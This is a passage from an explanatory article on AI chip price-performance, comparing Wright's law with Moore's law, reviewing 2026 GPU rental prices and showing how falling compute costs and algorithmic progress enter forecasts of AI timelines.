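The right row depends on which chips provide the experience that makes AI chips cheaper, and this can't be determined from the price record. Foundries also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, and what they learn from those may carry over to AI chips. The relevant total might then be the output of all advanced semiconductors, which almost certainly grows more slowly than the output of AI chips. In that case the learning rate would be high, but a slump in AI orders would do little to slow the fall in cost, because AI chips would be only part of the total. If most of the useful experience comes from AI chips themselves, the learning rate would be lower and a slump would slow the fall in cost more.

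### Price, cost and delivered speed

Wright's law concerns the cost of production, whereas Epoch AI's figures are what the chips' main owners paid. For Nvidia chips, that price includes Nvidia's profit margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is usually much closer to the production cost.

Google's TPU v6e has about 93% of the H100's peak speed, and Epoch estimates that it costs Google roughly $4,100, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The chips differ in other ways, such as memory, but much of the gap is probably Nvidia's margin. A constant percentage margin would leave the learning rate unchanged, but if Nvidia's margin widened during the boom, production costs fell faster than prices. If buyers shift from Nvidia's chips to in-house ones, average performance per dollar rises even if no chip gets cheaper to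 make.

Epoch's method also hides most of the learning on any one model of chip, which is the kind Wright measured, because it assigns nearly every chip one price for its whole life. The exception is the H100, priced at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Cumulative sales of the H100 and its close relative, the H200, rose about 17-fold between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or four doublings. After inflation, the H100's price fell only about 5% per doubling. Nvidia may well have learned to make the chip more cheaply and kept the savings while demand was strong, but for buyers, nearly all of the improvement in price-performance came from new models.

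Measured price-performance also depends on what the price covers. The 2026 series counts only the chip or the module that carries it. In other work, Epoch AI has divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, which includes the cost of the rest of the server and the connections between chips. These costs may not fall at the same rate as chip prices.

Performance is no easier to define. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, a pace known as Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on a Blackwell chip. The Blackwell figure also assumes that half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Developers benefit from smaller formats when their models work well enough with them, but chip designers can't keep halving the number of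 bits. Epoch removes this effect from its trend by weighting performance by the number of bits.

All of these studies use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach, often because the chip has to wait for data from memory. In the Nvidia record, memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, so price-performance for work that depends mainly on moving data has improved far more slowly than peak speed per dollar.

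The error can also go the other way. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work the world's chips can do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. His estimate covers running models rather than training them, so it doesn't show that training became cheaper at the same pace.

### Rental prices in 2026

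Many developers rent chips by the hour, and rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the market had expected the H100's price to fall because they thought the newer Blackwell chips would make it obsolete.

Demand grew faster than supply, largely because of coding agents and image and video generators. Memory prices also rose several-fold, and server makers raised prices by more than their component costs had risen. Some rental companies then postponed or abandoned new data centres, which made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

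Rents were still high in the autumn. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions for the H100 was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By 28 November, the implied rental price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, was $9.52 an hour, and H100 rents had risen again that week (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

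Epoch counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the November price comes to roughly $3.80 per H100-equivalent hour, more than the October transaction price of an H100. The comparison is loose because the two prices come from different measures, but it suggests that renting the newer chip was not a cheaper way to get peak computing power. Customers may have paid the premium because Blackwell chips do more useful work than their peak speed implies, which would fit Li's findings on inference.

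The increase is compatible with Wright's law, since production costs may have kept falling while rental companies and their suppliers charged more, but it limits how well the law can predict a developer's bill. Cumulative production of AI compute was still growing quickly in 2026, yet a training run on rented H100s cost more in the autumn than a year earlier, unless the developer used fewer chip-hours.

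## How falling compute costs enter AI timelines

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability start from an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Operations per dollar depend on a chip's price-performance, the length of the training run, and the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The mid-range assumptions in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) are that an H100 costs about $36,000, including its share of servers and networking, and runs at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days. A developer that buys $1 billion of this hardware would then get about 10^26 operations.

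Algorithmic progress multiplies the result, and forecasters call the product effective compute. They estimate how much of it a given kind of AI would need, project each factor forward, and look for the year in which a developer could afford the run. If effective compute has to grow by a factor N, the wait is

years = ln N / (s + p + a)

where s, p and a are the yearly growth rates, in logarithmic terms, of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The hardware cost curve determines only p, so it matters most when the other two are small.

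Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when someone could pay for it. She assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a generalised Moore's law. That implies a 16-fold gain per decade, whereas the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 would give a 54-fold gain. If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, this difference over a decade moves the arrival date by only about six months.

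### How later models treat hardware

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the same ingredients as Cotra's report. Epoch's 2025 projections are narrower and predict how many notable models will exceed a given amount of training compute. Epoch multiplies investment in the largest training run by price-performance and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year until the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and then 20% a year as power and chips run short. Price-performance grows only 1.3-fold a year because chips get more expensive as well as faster.

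Hardware efficiency had little effect on Epoch's projection of the number of models above 10^26 operations. Epoch's uncertainty about hardware efficiency and training time spans a factor of 3 to 10, while its uncertainty about investment spans a factor of about 300 by 2030. Epoch acknowledged that heavy investment might speed up hardware improvement, which is close to what Wright's law asserts, but left this effect out of its projection.

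Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, does include a link between money and hardware progress. It runs through research spending rather than production:

yearly growth of H = θ · H^(−φ) · R^λ

Here H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, R is spending on hardware research, and the Greek letters are constants. A positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In GATE, progress also slows as hardware approaches physical limits.

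Cumulative production doesn't appear in this equation, but the equation can still behave like Wright's law. If research spending stays constant and φ is positive, the solution, ignoring physical limits, is

H(t) = H₀ · (1 + φ·g·t)^(1/φ)

where g is the initial growth rate. Wright's law gives the same shape when annual output stays constant, with 1/φ in place of the exponent b. A forecaster who thinks research causes the fall in cost, and that production has nothing to do with it, may therefore still expect progress to slow when budgets stop growing.

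In *GATE*, learning makes compute cheaper, but rapid investment makes it more expensive in the short run. In the simplest version of the cost formula, a unit of compute costs 1 + a·k/2 times its normal price, where k is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock and a is a constant. *GATE* uses a steeper version, on the grounds that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production and that the industry depends on specialised equipment. The rise in H100 rental prices during 2026 looks like an example of this effect.

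### Why frontier training cost rises

Cheaper compute hasn't made frontier models cheaper to train, because developers use so much more of it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It estimates that frontier training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 3.5-fold a year.

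The estimated cost of training a model depends heavily on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting energy and the value the chips lost during the run. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. By their method, chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive, so a 100-day run on $1 billion of new hardware would use up roughly $90 million of its value. Purchase costs grew 2.5-fold a year, and the growth rate depends much less on what is counted.

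Hardware records show more directly that total cost can rise while unit cost falls. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved about 1.3-fold a year, but owners also installed 1.6 times as many chips each year.

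As compute got cheaper, AI developers had good reason to use more of it rather than spend less on training. More training compute tends to produce a better model, and Epoch noted in 2025 that AI revenue was growing about as fast as investment in the largest training runs. A developer whose competitors are scaling up can save money by training last year's model more cheaply only if it is willing to sell nothing better. Timelines therefore depend mostly on how long the largest training runs can keep growing.

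### What happens when spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that training compute can't keep growing at its current pace for long. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 A100 chips, to the one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, which would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. Total computing speed increases about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance accounts for only about 1.39-fold a year of this, and larger budgets account for most of the rest.

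Nesov estimated that the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and the cost of such systems was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considered plausible only if AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets level off, training compute can grow only as fast as price-performance. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes about 5.5 years at 3.55-fold a year and 21 years at 1.39-fold.

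Readers of Nesov's post mostly accepted that growth would slow but disputed by how much. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that a one-time saving of 60% would take less than three years off a wait of more than twenty. Another reader based his estimate on chip supply instead of budgets, multiplying performance per unit of chip area by the area factories produce and by the share used for one training run. He expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 15 to 16 years.

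Compute spending had not levelled off by late 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. These totals include research and serving customers, so they don't show how much went into any one training run.

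### Flat spending under each law

Nesov assumes that price-performance would keep improving at the same rate after budgets levelled off, as it would under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, this improvement would slow down.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration, not a published forecast. Suppose the world's spending on AI chips becomes constant. The compute sold each year is then proportional to price-performance P, which under Wright's law is proportional to cumulative production x raised to the power b. With both measured relative to their values when spending levels off,

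dx/dt = r · x^b and P = x^b

where r is the growth rate of cumulative production at that moment. The solution is

P(t) = (1 + (1 − b)·r·t)^(b/(1 − b))

The fit to Epoch's data gave b = 0.33, and growth of 3.3-fold a year makes r about 1.19. The formula then reduces to roughly √(1 + 0.8t).

| Years of flat spending | Moore's law at 49% a year | Nesov's 39% a year | Wright's law, counting AI compute only |
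|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 5.2× | 2.2× |
| 10 | 54× | 27× | 3.0× |
| 20 | 2,900× | 725× | 4.1× |

The laws' projections barely differ after one year but differ 18-fold after ten. Under Wright's law, price-performance grows 34% in the first year but only about 5% in the tenth. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for the inputs to b changes the ten-year gain to between 2-fold and 6-fold, so uncertainty about the learning rate doesn't eliminate the difference between the laws.

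The result depends more on what counts as experience. The calculation assumes that chipmakers learn only from making AI chips. If they learn from making all semiconductors, the exponent is larger, about 2.19 if the total grows 20% a year. If flat AI spending then cut that growth from 20% to 15%, price-performance would still improve 36% a year, or about 21-fold in ten years. That is much closer to Moore's law than to Wright's law applied to AI chips alone.

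The wider count has some support. The reader who started from chip supply estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. Most of the practice with each new process would have come from making chips for phones and ordinary computers. But AI's share has probably risen since, and practice with a manufacturing process doesn't improve the design of AI chips. A threefold gain in ten years still looks like a pessimistic extreme.

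### Calendar time or cumulative investment

Semiconductors have a much longer history than AI chips, so they might show which law a forecaster should use. This question came up in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 timelines model, which relates effective compute to METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. One commenter preferred to extend the time-horizon trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale against date, until investment collapsed or AI greatly sped up research. He guessed that a forecast of chip progress made in 1990 and based on investment would have done badly.

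His evidence was a chart he asked Claude to make. Transistor counts tracked cumulative investment much more closely than annual revenue or annual investment, but they tracked calendar time slightly more closely still. He ended the fit around 2010, when the original Moore's law began to fail, and conceded that cumulative investment would probably fit better than calendar time after then. He thought this was only because companies cut investment growth in response to slower progress.

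Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't change the trend if a massive one would disrupt it. The first commenter suggested that much progress has to happen in sequence, so extra money can't speed it up much, and that other influences tend to cancel out. A third participant made Sahal's point that if production grows exponentially, a learning curve gives a smooth line when plotted against time.

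A slightly better fit on a quickly made chart is very weak evidence that progress depends on time rather than investment, since the two rose together for decades. The years after 2010 are more informative because investment growth changed. The commenter thinks slow progress caused the slow investment in those years, but slow investment could just as plausibly have caused the slow progress.

### The challenge from algorithmic progress

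Falling compute costs matter less if most progress comes from better methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that people often overestimate the models' compute. By the calculation at the start of this section, $1 billion of H100s can do 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is far below the budgets in Nesov's projection.

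In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models could be exceptions that used more compute. He nevertheless halved his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Such corrections change two terms of the identity, compute and algorithmic efficiency. If a model reached its level of ability with half the compute that forecasters had assumed, its algorithms must have been about twice as efficient as the forecasters had thought.

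Hardware price-performance accounts for only a small part of the growth in effective compute. Its share is about 11% in logarithmic terms, using Nesov's figures for compute and Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year instead, the share rises to 14%. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a level of ability that others have already reached. At 60-fold, the share is 6%.

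The choice between the two laws also matters much less if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year regardless of hardware progress. After spending levelled off, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would then take about 3.2 years under Moore's law and 3.5 years under Wright's. Without algorithmic progress, it would take 17 years under Moore's law and longer than any period relevant to forecasting under the narrow version of Wright's law.

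Algorithmic progress probably depends on hardware. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. Growth in METR's time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute, so slower compute growth slows progress from both compute and algorithms. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that software can't keep accelerating its own improvement without more compute.

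METR attributed about 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share falls below half after counting the extra research compute that Anthropic would have had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive. He models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour can come from people or AI.

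That formula gives a rough idea of how cheaper hardware could also speed up software progress. Suppose labour and the research budget stay constant for ten years, so that research compute grows only with price-performance. A 54-fold gain under Moore's law would make software progress about six times as fast as at the start, while a threefold gain under Wright's law would make it only 1.6 times as fast. The estimate does not account for good ideas probably becoming harder to find, or for the much greater supply of labour that AI systems could provide. Even so, a forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware will understate how much a slower fall in compute costs could delay advanced AI.
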